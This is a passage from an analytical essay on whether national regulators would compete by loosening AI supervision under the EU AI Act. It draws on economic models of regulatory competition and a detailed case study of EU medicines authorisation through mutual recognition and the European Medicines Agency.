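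Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that the competition helped shareholders. Investors pay less for shares in a company if the law lets its managers cheat them. The company then finds it harder to raise money, which hurts its managers, and the state that wrote the bad law loses business. Ahdieh (2012) summarises Winter's conclusion as a "race to the top". The argument requires that investors notice bad law and that the discount is large enough to worry the managers, who usually decide where to incorporate.

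It is hard to tell from Delaware's record who was right. Mark Roe's *Delaware's Competition* points out that Congress can take over any part of company law, and that people in Delaware know this. Fear of Congress might therefore be the reason if Delaware's law is good, while Congress may have found the law tolerable if it is bad. States do compete for companies: Bloomberg Law's *Nevada Reincorporation Trend Tied to Amended Code* (2025) reports that Nevada and Texas changed their laws to attract them and that Delaware quickly amended its own in response. Predictions of an exodus from Delaware look premature, since *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* finds that 2025 was apparently one of its best years for incorporations. Neither the rivalry nor the number of incorporations shows whether shareholders gained.

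Winter's mechanism would be much weaker for AI. Shareholders can protect themselves by paying less for a share, but a hospital has no similar protection against criminals who use a model to attack its network. Such harm lowers the provider's share price only as far as investors expect it to lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Some business customers might pay more for a model that a respected authority has tested, which would give a provider a reason to choose a strict supervisor. I expect this would protect those customers better than it would protect everyone else.

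Roe's point about Congress applies more directly. The Commission is due to review enforcement by 2029, so national authorities that want to keep their powers have a reason not to be conspicuously lenient.

### A game between two regulators

Revesz (1997) explains in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* that the race to the bottom has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, and then criticises the idea. In the version below, each regulator can be strict or lax. The payoffs combine safety and investment, and the first number in each cell is regulator A's.

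| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two national regulators, A and B, can each be strict or lax, and each gets a payoff of 3 if both are strict. If B is strict, A can raise its payoff to 4 by being lax, because providers move to its country. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being lax and only 1 by staying strict. Being lax is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each, although both would prefer 3. This can happen even if neither regulator is corrupt or indifferent to safety. If they deal with each other for years, they may both stay strict, provided that each can see when the other has relaxed and cares enough about the future.

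Richard Revesz, a law professor who first attacked the race-to-the-bottom argument in 1992, doubts that the payoffs usually look like this. He asks why competition is harmful when states "sell" the right to locate in them if it is desirable between sellers of ordinary goods. He relies on a 1988 model by Oates and Robert Schwab, in which investment moves freely between jurisdictions and workers stay put. Looser pollution standards bring in investment, which raises wages, but residents have to live with the pollution. Each jurisdiction therefore loosens its standards only until the extra wages equal the value residents put on the damage. In the model, this is also the best level for society, so the competition does no harm.

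The result depends on strong assumptions: no pollution crosses a border, each jurisdiction is too small to affect the return on capital, and firms pay just enough tax to cover the public services they use. If a government taxes investment more heavily than that, each new factory brings in surplus revenue and standards become too lax. If it subsidises factories, perhaps for the prestige, standards become too strict. Revesz concludes that competition can make standards either too lax or too strict, and that it is not a general reason for central minimum standards.

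He also argues that central standards wouldn't end a race if there was one. Suppose one state attracts factories with weak pollution rules and another with weak worker-safety rules. If the central government imposes strict pollution rules on both, the first state may weaken worker safety to keep its factories. Preventing this would mean centralising all regulation and taxation. This argument seems too pessimistic for AI. It would be an improvement if governments competed for providers through tax breaks instead of careless model evaluation, because a tax break uses a government's own money, while careless evaluation puts 26 other countries at risk.

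Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, separates two questions that the debate often treats as one: whether competition makes standards laxer, and whether the result is undesirable. If standards were too strict to begin with, lowering them could leave people better off.

The American evidence on pollution doesn't show a general race to the bottom. According to Oates, about 82 local air pollution programmes existed by 1956, well before the federal standards of 1970, and national emissions of particulates had been falling since the late 1940s. Emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, however, kept rising until 1970. Some states later adopted stricter pesticide rules than federal law required. Oates considers the theory inconclusive and stresses that researchers had few estimates of how much damage the competition does.

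Revesz accepts a different argument for central action, which is that a state has too little reason to prevent harm to its neighbours. This problem exists even if no company moves. Adler (2012) expects competition to improve policy but makes the same exception, because his argument holds only if states can't shift the harm from their choices onto others.

### Refusing entry

In the game above, a provider that moves to the lax country can still sell in the strict one. If the country of sale can refuse entry, the provider gains much less by moving. Suppose that refusal works perfectly, so the lax regulator's payoff against a strict one falls from 4 to 2, and the strict regulator's rises from 1 to 3:

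| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A is lax | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each regulator now gets a payoff of 3 for being strict and 2 for being lax, whatever the other does. If refusal only partly works, the payoffs lie between those in the two tables. If they change in proportion to how well refusal works, refusal must be more than half effective to stop the race to lower standards. A country can probably make refusal that effective for an online chatbot, but not for a model that people have downloaded.

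Refusal also deprives a country's own users of the model. If that loss exceeds 1, the strict country will give in when the other regulator is lax but will still prefer to be strict when the other is strict. It is then stable for both regulators to be strict or for both to be lax, and which outcome occurs depends largely on what each expects the other to do.

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how a government's power to keep products out of its market can raise standards. He called this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, so they built cleaner cars, and other American governments later adopted similar rules. The effect requires a market large and rich enough that companies will adapt to its rules, and a government that can keep out products that break them. It works best for rules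 about the product itself and less well for rules about how it is made, because an inspector can test an imported car's exhaust but can't tell from the car whether the factory polluted the local river.

Anu Bradford, a law professor, extended the idea to the EU and named it the "Brussels effect", in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. She gives five conditions under which companies apply EU rules worldwide:

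- The EU market is too large to give up.
- The EU has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- It chooses strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to European consumers.
- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for the EU.

The last condition is the most doubtful for AI. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, but a provider can add a safeguard for European users only, or withhold a model from them. Meta did something like this in 2024, when its licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded individuals and companies based in the EU. Evaluation is harder to confine to Europe, because a provider that finds a dangerous capability while testing a model for the European market also knows about it when offering the model elsewhere.

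Bradford's first two conditions also favour acting as a union. If Malta alone threatened to exclude a model, the provider might leave Malta, but giving up the whole single market would be much harder.

### The same law, enforced differently

Most of these theories concern written rules, but authorities can also compete through enforcement when the law is identical. An authority that wants to please a company can investigate slowly, accept weak commitments or interpret an unclear term in the company's favour. Suppose a company could save €100 million by skipping a required test, and the fine is €600 million in every country. If an authority catches half of such breaches, the expected fine is €300 million, so skipping the test is unprofitable. If it catches only one in twenty, the expected fine falls to €30 million and skipping the test becomes profitable.

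Revesz's argument about shifting competition applies here, although his own examples are other laws and taxes. A government that can't change the AI Act's duties can still give its authority a small budget, and it may do so for reasons other than attracting companies. The American Prospect (2001) made this point about American pollution law, noting that inspectors are expensive and that states also have to pay for schools, roads and health care. If an authority issues few fines, it is hard to tell from outside whether it is lenient, it lacks money, or companies are obeying the law.

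Competition over enforcement is harder to stop than competition over rules because enforcement is harder to compare. Anyone can read two statutes, but to find out whether an authority examined a model carefully, another authority might have to repeat much of the examination. Without that knowledge, regulators can't easily hold each other to a promise to be strict, and investors or customers can't reward the better supervisor. A single EU law therefore solves only part of the problem. The usual remedies are to have a central body enforce the law, to let it overrule national authorities, or to let the country where a product is sold take action. The EU has tried versions of these in medicines, data protection and banking, with mixed results.

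### Providers of the most capable models

In the Oates and Schwab model, competition is harmless only when jurisdictions are too small to influence the market. The most capable AI models come from only a few companies, and where one of them puts its European headquarters could matter a lot to a small country. Such a company can also negotiate with several governments at once. These conditions make strategic behaviour more likely, and with it the kind of game in the first table.

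Most of these companies are based outside the EU, which could push standards up instead. Revesz notes that a state may be too strict if a firm's owners live elsewhere and the firm can't move its investment. A member state without a large AI developer of its own may lose little by being strict, because foreign shareholders would bear much of the lost profit. It would still lose something, since local firms build products on the models. France, the home of the model developer Mistral, has more to lose, and it resisted binding rules on models in 2023. Member states probably differ more in their interests than in their attitudes to risk.

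Governments hope that AI companies will bring jobs, tax revenue and data centres, but lenient supervision is a rather poor way to attract them. A provider can place its legal representative in one country, its engineers in another and its computers in a third. Cheap electricity and quick building permits are likely to do more to attract a data centre than a lenient regulator. There is still a risk, because moving a legal base costs a provider so little that even a small difference in leniency could justify the move. A government might also offer leniency in the hope that larger investments will follow.

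If home countries supervised model providers, the countries where the models are sold couldn't refuse them entry, and regulators could compete for providers by lowering standards. The AI Act avoids this by supervising model providers centrally. For most AI systems, national authorities can act on their own markets wherever the developer is based, which gives them something close to the power to refuse entry. Member states therefore have fairly little room to compete by lowering standards under the present law. They would have more if the EU gave authority over models to the provider's home country.

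Under central supervision, the EU still competes with the rest of the world. The Commission, like a member state, may want to attract AI investment or fear that providers will release their models later in Europe than in America. It can bargain with access to a far larger market than any member state can, but only if it is willing to refuse a model that many Europeans want.

### The value of trying different things

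An early rule can also be a bad one, and if every country has to follow it, nobody can see how an alternative would have worked. American states have often tried policies before the federal government adopted them. California's 1967 standards for car emissions became the basis for later federal ones. In *Environmental Federalism*, Oates gives the example of emissions trading, in which polluters buy and sell permits. State and local trials showed that it could work and exposed flaws in its design. He doubts that Congress would have created the successful national programme for sulphur emissions in 1990 without those trials.

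There is a good case for similar experiments in model evaluation, because researchers don't yet know which tests best predict harm in the real world. Several teams using different methods might find out sooner than one team using a standard set of tests. But they have to publish enough for others to compare the results, and providers may want to keep details of their models secret. A central supervisor could pay national teams to test the same model in different ways and then make one decision itself, so these experiments don't require 27 separate decisions about each model.

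Different national decisions are most useful when the effects of each decision stay within the country that made it. If Finland allows an AI tutor in its schools and Austria doesn't, both countries can learn from the results without exposing Austrian pupils to the tutor. But if Finland allows the release of a model that helps people attack computer networks, attackers can use it against Austrian networks whether or not Austria agreed to the release.

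## Medicines under mutual recognition: how firms chose their assessor

Medicines are probably the closest thing the EU has to a test of regulatory competition over product assessment. For most medicines sold in several member states, the company chooses the reference member state, whose assessment the other countries must normally accept. Governments took 30 years to agree to this, mainly because their agencies didn't trust one another's work.

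### Common rules without trust

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors prescribed the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects. The scandal showed how little control most European governments had over the medicines companies sold. In 1965 the six countries of the European Economic Community adopted a directive that required each of them to authorise medicines before sale, based on quality, safety and efficacy. Feick (2005), in *Learning and interest accommodation in policy and institutional change*, reports that the Commission also wanted countries to recognise each other's authorisations, but governments refused.

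The plan was then to make national rules so similar that countries would voluntarily recognise each other's authorisations. The 1965 directive was too vague for this because it required clinical studies without specifying what they had to cover. Two directives in 1975 added detailed requirements for trials and an optional route called the Community Procedure. A company with an authorisation in one country could ask at least five others to accept it. A committee of national experts discussed any objections, but its opinions were not binding. *Mutual Recognition and the Ever-incomplete Internal Market for Pharmaceuticals* (Röttger-Wirtz, 2020) reports that companies used the procedure only four times in its first four years, and at least one country objected each time. They made 41 applications in eight years. A 1983 reform reduced the minimum to two other countries and renamed the route the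 Multi-State Procedure, but countries still objected in every case.

Feick, who interviewed more than 50 people in agencies, governments, industry and consumer groups, argues that detailed rules still left agencies a lot of discretion. Assessors have to decide, for example, whether a trial should last six months or twelve, which safety tests are most appropriate, and how much benefit justifies a side effect. Two agencies can apply the same directive to the same data and disagree without either making a mistake. An agency that accepts a foreign assessment also risks being blamed if the medicine later harms people at home, and thalidomide had made governments very aware of that risk.

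The Commission proposed automatic recognition in 1980 and again in the mid-1980s, at least for medicines with new active substances, but failed both times. It also hoped to rely on the Court of Justice's 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* ruling, under which companies can generally sell a product across the common market once they lawfully sell it in one member state. But the ruling let countries keep barriers that protect public health, and the Court never required automatic recognition for medicines.

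Some trust did develop, mostly because regulators spent years on the same committees. One of Feick's interviewees recalled that officials in a German ministry in the 1960s might return a document in English unread, noting that English was not the official working language. Thirty years later, more and more German regulators worked in English with their foreign counterparts and wanted the European procedures to succeed. Nearly all the regulators Feick interviewed said that this kind of contact had mattered. Agencies also agreed more often on high-technology medicines, for which a separate procedure from 1987 made them wait for the shared committee's opinion. They had fewer earlier national decisions on biotechnology to defend.

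### How the binding procedure works

A 1993 reform, in force from 1995, sent the most innovative medicines to a new centralised procedure and created a binding mutual recognition procedure for the rest. Until the end of 1997, companies could file separate applications in several countries at once. Since January 1998, a company that wants to sell a medicine in more than one member state has had to use mutual recognition unless the medicine goes through the centralised procedure.

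Suppose a company has a Danish authorisation for a blood-pressure tablet and wants to sell it in Germany, Spain and Poland. It asks Denmark to act as reference member state and sends the same file to all four countries. Denmark writes or updates its assessment report, and the other three have 90 days to approve it. They can refuse only because of a "potential serious risk to public health", which they must explain in detail. A German assessor who would have preferred a different trial design has no grounds to object unless the design creates such a risk. If all three approve, the company ends up with four national authorisations based on one assessment.

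If a country objects, the dispute moves to the European level in stages. The time limits below come from the EU medicines directive's chapter on the *Mutual recognition procedure and decentralised procedure*, as amended in 2004.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment report | Reference member state | 90 days, or 120 if no country has authorised the medicine yet |
| Approval or objection | The other countries in the application | 90 days |
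| Attempt to reach agreement | Coordination group of national representatives | 60 days |
| Scientific opinion | Committee at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) | 60 days |
| Binding decision | Commission, after consulting national governments | About 67 days |
| National authorisation or refusal | Each country | 30 days |

For a new medicine, these limits add up to about eight months if nobody objects, and 14 months if a dispute goes as far as a Commission decision. Pauses for the company to prepare its answers, or a request to re-examine the opinion, can lengthen the process. The Commission's decision also binds the reference member state, so a company that loses the dispute can lose its existing authorisation there.

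In one such case, the company iQur applied to sell ribavirin, an antiviral, with Denmark as its reference member state. It used a legal route that lets companies rely on published literature for substances with a long record of medical use. *Reflections on Decisions Made on the Well-Established Use of Medicinal Products* describes how the dispute reached the EMA in December 2007. The Commission refused authorisation in October 2008, partly because iQur hadn't shown enough systematic use of the substance outside clinical trials.

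The duty to accept another agency's work is strict. Denmark authorised a generic (a copy of an existing medicine) made by the company Synthon, relying on data from the original manufacturer. The UK refused to recognise the authorisation because it didn't consider the generic similar enough to the original. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that a country can't make recognition depend on its own second assessment, and that such a refusal can make it liable for the company's losses. Germany's highest administrative court ruled in 2013, in a case about a veterinary medicine, that an agency is neither obliged nor entitled to review the reference state's assessment unless there is a serious health risk. These rulings prevent duplicated work, but they make the company's choice of assessor more important, because a lenient assessment in one country is harder to correct in another.

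### Withdrawing to avoid arbitration

Until 2004 a company could easily avoid binding arbitration by withdrawing its application in the country that objected. Suppose a company had a Dutch authorisation and applied in Belgium, Austria and Italy, and Italy objected that the medicine might be unsafe for older patients. The company could lose all four markets if the dispute went to arbitration, but withdrawing the Italian application ended the dispute and let it sell in the other three. Most companies seem to have preferred to withdraw. Feick reports that fewer than 4% of the cases in which national evaluations differed ended in binding arbitration.

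As a result, nobody decided whether objections like Italy's were right. Depending on the answer, either patients in the other three countries could go on taking an unsafe medicine or Italian patients went without a useful one. Agencies also had little reason to object carefully, because a weak objection could keep a medicine out of the country about as well as a strong one.

The Commission hired two firms, CMS Cameron McKenna and Andersen Consulting, to review the system. They sent questionnaires to companies and consulted national agencies, ministries, and patient and professional associations. Their 2000 report, summarised in *Towards a European FDA?* (Broscheid and Feick, 2005), concluded that there was "no true mutual recognition". Countries were repeating assessments they should have accepted, and the public-health exception was so unclear that they could use it for points only remotely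 related to health. Companies also complained that arbitration kept medicines off the market in countries that had already approved them.

The review relied heavily on the views of interested parties, and companies stood to gain from describing objections as excessive. But the complaint is consistent with the rest of the record. Countries had objected under every voluntary version of the procedure, and the binding version let companies withdraw before anyone could impose a decision.

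### The 2004 reforms

The Commission proposed changes in 2001, and the European Parliament responded with about 1,000 amendments. Negotiators were under pressure to finish before ten countries joined the EU in May 2004, and they did so on 31 March.

The largest practical change was a second route, the decentralised procedure, for medicines that no member state has authorised yet. The company still picks the reference member state, but that country circulates a draft and the others can comment before any of them decides. An adviser to the Court of Justice later compared this to cooking with friends, and the older procedure to sharing a meal already cooked. An agency can change a draft more easily than it can admit that it authorised a medicine on the wrong terms.

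An informal group of national officials had tried to settle disputes since 1995, and the reform also replaced it with the official coordination group. If the company asks, countries that approve a medicine can now authorise it without waiting for arbitration, which dealt with one of the companies' complaints. The Commission had to define "potential serious risk", and its 2006 guideline requires a "significant probability" of a serious hazard, such as death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability or a birth defect.

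The reform also made arbitration compulsory, although the Commission's proposal had left it optional. If the countries can't agree within 60 days, the case goes to the EMA. The directive doesn't mention withdrawal at this stage, but the Commission and Parliament interpreted it to mean that the case continues even if the company withdraws its application in the objecting country. Feick expected that companies might challenge this interpretation in court. Röttger-Wirtz, writing 15 years later, treats it as settled that companies can no longer avoid arbitration by withdrawing. They can still withdraw before an objection becomes a formal referral.

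### Fewer disputes

Disputes fell sharply after the reform. Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues (2015), in *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications*, examined all 10,392 mutual recognition and decentralised procedures that agencies finished between 2006 and 2013. Countries referred 14.5% of cases to the coordination group in 2006 and 1.6% in 2013. Annual referrals dropped from 93 in 2007 to 15 in 2010, while the number of finished procedures rose from 827 to 1,777. Röttger-Wirtz reports that the referral rate was 0.8% in 2019.

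Part of the fall in the referral rate comes from the move to the decentralised procedure, whose share of all cases rose from 47% in 2007 to 75% in 2019. Between 2006 and 2013, countries referred 1.8% of cases under this procedure, compared with 8.6% under the older one. If these rates had stayed the same, the move would have lowered the overall rate from about 5.4% to 3.5%, so most of the fall must have other causes.

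Röttger-Wirtz concludes that trust between agencies has improved significantly, which is plausible, but companies have also learned to avoid disputes. Ebbers and colleagues mention better applications and clearer guidance, but also suspect that companies apply only in selected countries or withdraw before a referral can begin. In their survey of companies, 16% of applications ended in withdrawal from at least one country, while 5% led to a referral. The companies said most withdrawals had nothing to do with safety, though a quarter of respondents said their company had withdrawn at least once over a safety concern.

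The survey is weak evidence, however. Only 16 of the 58 companies replied, and the association of generic manufacturers declined to take part, although generics made up 78% of all the procedures. The survey is enough to show that early withdrawal still happens, but not how much of the fall in disputes is due to trust and how much to companies avoiding agencies that might object.

The outcomes of the 377 referrals don't settle this either. The coordination group resolved 72% of them by consensus, and only 19% ended with the application being refused or withdrawn. Since a country may object only to a potentially serious risk, many of the objections look unnecessary, but some may have led to narrower permitted uses, which Ebbers and colleagues didn't count. Thirty of the referrals were mainly about the wording of the official product information, and only one of those applications failed. Such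 wording can still matter for safety, for instance when it tells doctors which patients shouldn't take the medicine.

### Which agencies companies choose

People who worry about forum shopping in medicines tend to treat three claims as one: that companies choose their assessor, that agencies compete to be chosen, and that patients are less safe as a result. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

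Companies choose which country leads the assessment of their medicine. Under the directive, the applicant must ask one member state to act as reference, but needs no connection to that country. Companies' choices have been fairly concentrated. Ebbers and colleagues found that five countries (the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, the UK and Sweden) had been the reference member state for 69% of the authorisations in the official index of these procedures. Röttger-Wirtz reports that the main German agency took part in 943 decentralised procedures in 2019 and led 286 of them. Agencies across the EU finished 996 decentralised procedures that year, so Germany probably led more than a quarter of them, though the two counts may not match exactly. The UK lost the role when it left the EU in January 2020.

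Forum shopping is one of several possible explanations for this concentration, and these figures are not enough to distinguish it from the others. A company might choose the Dutch agency because it is lenient, or because it is quick, has specialists in the right disease, or handled the company's last application well. Large agencies can also take on more cases, and all five countries had experienced regulators.

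Mutual recognition has advantages for countries that companies rarely choose as their assessor. According to research that Röttger-Wirtz cites, Croatia granted 45% more authorisations after it joined the EU because it could rely on other countries' assessments. It still had to build expert teams to take part, since it has to check the reference state's report for problems.

### Whether agencies compete for the work

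Companies pay agencies a fee for each application, so agencies have a reason to want the reference role. In *Harmonising and competing for medicines regulation*, Abraham and Lewis (1999) argue that this created an internal market in which agencies were under pressure to "sell themselves" as the fastest. The two sociologists drew on 42 interviews with regulators, industry scientists and the company staff who deal with agencies, in Brussels, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK. In *Making harmonisation work*, they add that agencies and industry had come to share an interest in rapid approval, which helped regulators compromise.

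At least half of the regulators interviewed were concerned that common European safety standards and competition for fees threatened public health. Swedish regulators were the most anxious. Most industry interviewees thought the new procedures would do no harm.

Regulators are well placed to know whether their own agency is chasing fees, and they had little obvious reason to invent the problem, so the interviews are decent evidence that agencies felt pressure to be fast. They are much weaker evidence of how common or strong that pressure was across the EU, because 42 people in a handful of places can't represent every agency, and the procedure had been compulsory for only about a year when the article came out. The result for regulators also combines worries about common standards with worries about competition, so it doesn't show how many were worried about competition alone.

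Purnhagen (2010), in *Competition of Agencies in European Pharmaceutical Law*, concludes instead that EU medicines law tends to avoid competition between agencies and that such competition was still exceptional in practice. The rules give this view some support. All countries apply the same criteria to the same file, other agencies can object to a poor assessment, and the EMA and the Commission settle what they can't agree on. An agency that wanted to attract companies by being lenient would still have to convince the other agencies to accept its reports.

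But Purnhagen asks a broader question, about rivalry between agencies over powers as well as work. Purnhagen also withholds some cases as confidential, so readers can't fully check the claim about practice. Harmonised criteria also do little to stop competition over speed. Röttger-Wirtz notes that in 2017 legal scholars were still worried about competition over fees, speed and even strictness. Separating speed from strictness makes the two views easier to reconcile. Competition over speed very likely existed, at least in the late 1990s, but there is little evidence of competition over strictness.

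### Whether safety suffers

An agency can be fast because it has more staff or better software, and a faster approval helps patients if the medicine is good. Competition harms safety only if agencies save time by checking less, or if they approve medicines that a more careful assessor would have rejected. Abraham and Lewis could not establish whether this was happening, because the procedures were too secret for them to verify either the regulators' fears or the industry's optimism.

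The most suggestive figures are in the study by Ebbers and colleagues, who compared what happened to disputed applications under different reference member states:

| Reference member state | Disputes referred, 2006–2013 | Ended in refusal or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 81 | 4 (5%) |
| Germany | 68 | 9 (13%) |
| Denmark | 54 | 29 (54%) |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 6 (12%) |
| Sweden | 37 | 0 (0%) |
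| All others | 86 | 22 (26%) |

More than half of the disputed applications that Denmark led failed, compared with none of Sweden's. This is roughly what we would expect if Denmark had been approving weak applications, but the figures cover only disputed cases. Ebbers and colleagues didn't have data on how many applications each country led in total, so Denmark may have handled hundreds of others without any problem. Different agencies also assessed different kinds of medicines, and the numbers are so small that a few companies with several similar applications each could account for much of the gap. These 29 applications also failed, which means that the other countries' objections worked as intended.

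That safeguard depends on other agencies reading the reports carefully. The Pharma Letter, a trade publication, reported that Abraham and Lewis had also found regulators who feared that time pressure was undermining this review. If so, the low referral rate of 0.8% would be weaker evidence that the assessments were good, because agencies that don't have time to read a report won't object to it.

The damage is probably limited because most of these applications are for generics, where the main question is whether the copy works in the same way as a medicine doctors have used for years. Only 6% came with a full set of the company's own data. Countries referred 10.5% of those applications, compared with 3.1% of the generics, so agencies disagreed more often when they had more to judge. Because the record consists mostly of generics, it is fairly weak evidence of how the choice of assessor would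 affect the safety of new medicines.

The claim that safety suffered is therefore plausible but unproven. A better test would take medicines of the same type and compare how often they needed new warnings or had to be withdrawn after approval, according to which reference member state assessed them and how quickly. It would have to account for companies taking their difficult applications to particular agencies, which could make a careful agency look worse than a careless one.

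## Medicines under central authorisation: how the EMA pools national expertise

A company with a new medicine usually can't choose its assessor. It applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), where a committee of national experts picks two of its members to lead the assessment. The Commission then makes one decision for the whole EU. The EMA's roughly 900 staff organise and support this work, but most of the assessors come from national agencies.

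### An opinion before any national decision

The EU first tried something like central authorisation in 1987, with the concertation procedure for biotechnology and other high-technology medicines. National agencies had to consult their shared committee before deciding on such a medicine, but its opinion wasn't binding and each country still made its own decision.

Agencies agreed more often under this procedure than under the voluntary recognition schemes of the same period, and Broscheid and Feick give two reasons. The first is that the products were new. An agency with years of decisions on blood-pressure tablets might have to admit a mistake if it accepted a foreign assessment, but no agency had a comparable record on products such as a hormone made by genetically engineered bacteria. The second is that the shared opinion came first, so officials could change their minds before their agency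 had committed itself.

The same medicines had both advantages, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The timing of countries' comments probably matters even for ordinary products. In the decentralised procedure, countries also comment before anyone decides, and the rate of disputes has been much lower than under the older form of mutual recognition.

The concertation procedure was also wasteful, since national agencies still insisted on doing their own assessments. The centralised procedure replaced it in 1995 and moved the final decision to the Commission. According to Broscheid and Feick, the law behind this change could not have passed without giving national agencies a large part in the assessment.

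### Which medicines go to EMA

The centralised procedure was at first compulsory only for biotechnology. It is now also compulsory for gene and cell therapies, medicines for rare diseases, and new active substances for certain conditions, including cancer, HIV and diabetes. Companies can choose it for other innovative medicines. A generic copy of a centrally authorised medicine can take either the central or a national route.

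A new law will require more medicines to go through central authorisation. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. The law enters into force on 23 December, and most of it will apply from December 2028. The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), requires in principle any medicine with a new active substance to use the central route, whatever disease it treats.

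### One application from start to finish

Suppose a Belgian company has developed an antibody against lung cancer. It sends EMA a letter of intent with its planned application date. National agencies then say whether they want to lead the assessment. The committee for human medicines (CHMP) appoints a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur from among its members and their alternates. It appoints them six to seven months before the planned date, according to *Update on Rapporteur appointments*, a presentation by Ganan Jimenez, head of EMA's committees department.

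EMA's *Procedural advice* on appointing rapporteurs (2025) sets out the selection criteria, which include the team's scientific competence, its experience with similar applications and its ability to deliver reports on time. The committee's chair makes the final choice. If the chair chooses the Swedish and Spanish members, each brings a team of assessors, mostly from their own agency. The safety committee, the PRAC, appoints its own rapporteur, who can come from a different country, to examine how the company plans to manage the medicine's risks.

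The number of lead agencies depends on how difficult the product is to assess. A full application, like the one for this antibody, needs two agencies from different countries, while a generic needs only one. Since March 2025 the EMA has also tested a single rapporteur for some biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines.

The two teams study the file separately at first. In the standard timetable, the first assessment is ready after about 80 days. Committee members from other countries comment on it, and by day 120 the committee sends the company a list of questions. The clock then stops until the company answers. The company might have to explain why some patients dropped out of the trial, or reanalyse the results for older patients. The teams then write a joint assessment, and the committee can ask further questions or invite the company to a hearing. The committee has to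 give its opinion by day 210, not counting the time the clock was stopped.

Each member state has one seat on the committee, and the members can add up to five experts to fill gaps in their knowledge. The committee tries to reach a consensus. If it can't, the majority's view becomes the opinion, and the members who disagree record their reasons. The Swedish and Spanish members know the file best, so they have a lot of influence over the outcome, but they can't approve the antibody by themselves.

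A company that receives a negative opinion can ask for a re-examination, and the committee must then appoint a different rapporteur. In 2025 the committee rejected Rezurock, a treatment for a complication of transplants, but after a re-examination it reversed its opinion in January 2026.

The Commission takes the final decision after consulting a committee of national officials, and a refusal keeps the medicine off the market in every member state. If a country raises an important new scientific question, the Commission can send the case back to EMA. The Commission must explain in detail any draft decision that differs from EMA's opinion. In practice, that opinion largely determines the decision. Broscheid and Feick describe it as a blueprint, and by 2005 national officials had never forced a case to the Council of Ministers.

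| Stage | Who acts | Limit now | Limit under the new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and opinion | CHMP, using the two teams' reports | 210 days | 180 days |
| Accelerated assessment, for medicines of major public interest | CHMP, using the two teams' reports | 150 days | 150 days |
| Answers to questions | Company | Clock stops | Clock stops |
| Re-examination, if the company asks for one | CHMP, with a new rapporteur | 60 days | 60 days |
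| Final decision | Commission | 67 days | 46 days |

The figure of 46 days comes from Chambers' *EU reaches pharma package deal*. The new law will also prevent a company from withdrawing its application once the committee has given its opinion, which closes a gap like the one that let companies avoid arbitration under mutual recognition. A company that withdraws earlier must give its reasons, and EMA will publish them along with any existing assessment report.

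### Monitoring after approval

A trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a side effect that harms one person in 20,000. EMA therefore runs a shared database, EudraVigilance, which received more than 1.7 million reports of suspected side effects in 2025, according to *Human medicines*, part of EMA's annual report. EMA reviewed 1,201 possible warning signs that year, about two thirds of which came from the database. The safety committee assessed 60 of them in depth, 33 confirmed by EMA and 27 by national agencies. Twenty-six of the 60 led to changes in the official product information.

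The rapporteur normally stays responsible for the medicine after approval, so the people who judge a new side effect often already know the trial data. This saves time, but they may have to admit that they missed something in their original assessment. The safety committee's own rapporteur is a partial check on their judgement.

At present, an authorisation lasts five years and must then be renewed, after which it normally has no end date. Under the new law, it will be unlimited from the start unless EMA's committees see a safety reason to require a renewal.

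### National assessors and their fees

EMA can call on more than 5,000 experts from over 50 national authorities, according to EMA's *European medicines regulatory network*. Most of them work for a national agency and also assess medicines for it, so their number is not a measure of EMA's capacity. EU law requires committee members to rely on the national agencies' scientific resources, and it forbids governments from giving committee members instructions that conflict with their work for EMA.

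Lead roles are not spread evenly among national agencies. EMA looks for expertise first, and an agency has to volunteer, which favours large agencies with experienced staff. In 2018 EMA was still offering lead roles on generics to what it called "newer" agencies, presumably those of countries that had joined the EU since 2004, because generics need little work after approval. A small agency also can't easily assemble the chemists, toxicologists, doctors and statisticians needed to assess a cancer antibody.

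EMA addresses this problem mainly through multinational teams, which it "strongly" encourages. The Swedish rapporteur could use a statistician from Estonia and a toxicologist from Portugal, and the three agencies would divide the payment. A country with one excellent specialist can contribute without having to lead, and its staff learn from the agencies that lead.

The system is vulnerable to companies that change their plans. National agencies reserve staff for the date in a company's letter of intent, and a delay can leave a team idle and then overloaded. According to Ganan Jimenez, the committees made 190 to 210 appointments a year for new applications between 2021 and 2023. Delays forced the committees to change between 4% and 8% of appointments over the period up to August 2024. Where EMA had to replace the rapporteur, the average delay was 19 months. Since January 2025, a company has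 had to pay a fee if it postpones its application by more than 60 days.

Companies pay for most of this. EMA's budget was about €600 million in 2025, and 91.4% of its income came from evaluating medicines and other business-related activities, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). The EU budget supplied 8.3%. For many years EMA passed about half of each application fee on to the agencies of the rapporteur and co-rapporteur. A new fee law, which has applied in full since January 2025, instead sets a fixed payment for each task. As under mutual recognition, national agencies therefore have a financial reason to want the work, but they must persuade the committee rather than the company to give it to them.

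### Approvals

EMA's output has grown since 2023, but most of the growth has little to do with innovation.

| Year | Medicines recommended | With a new active substance | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | 39 | 38 |
| 2024 | 114 | 46 | 68 |
| 2025 | 104 | 38 | 66 |

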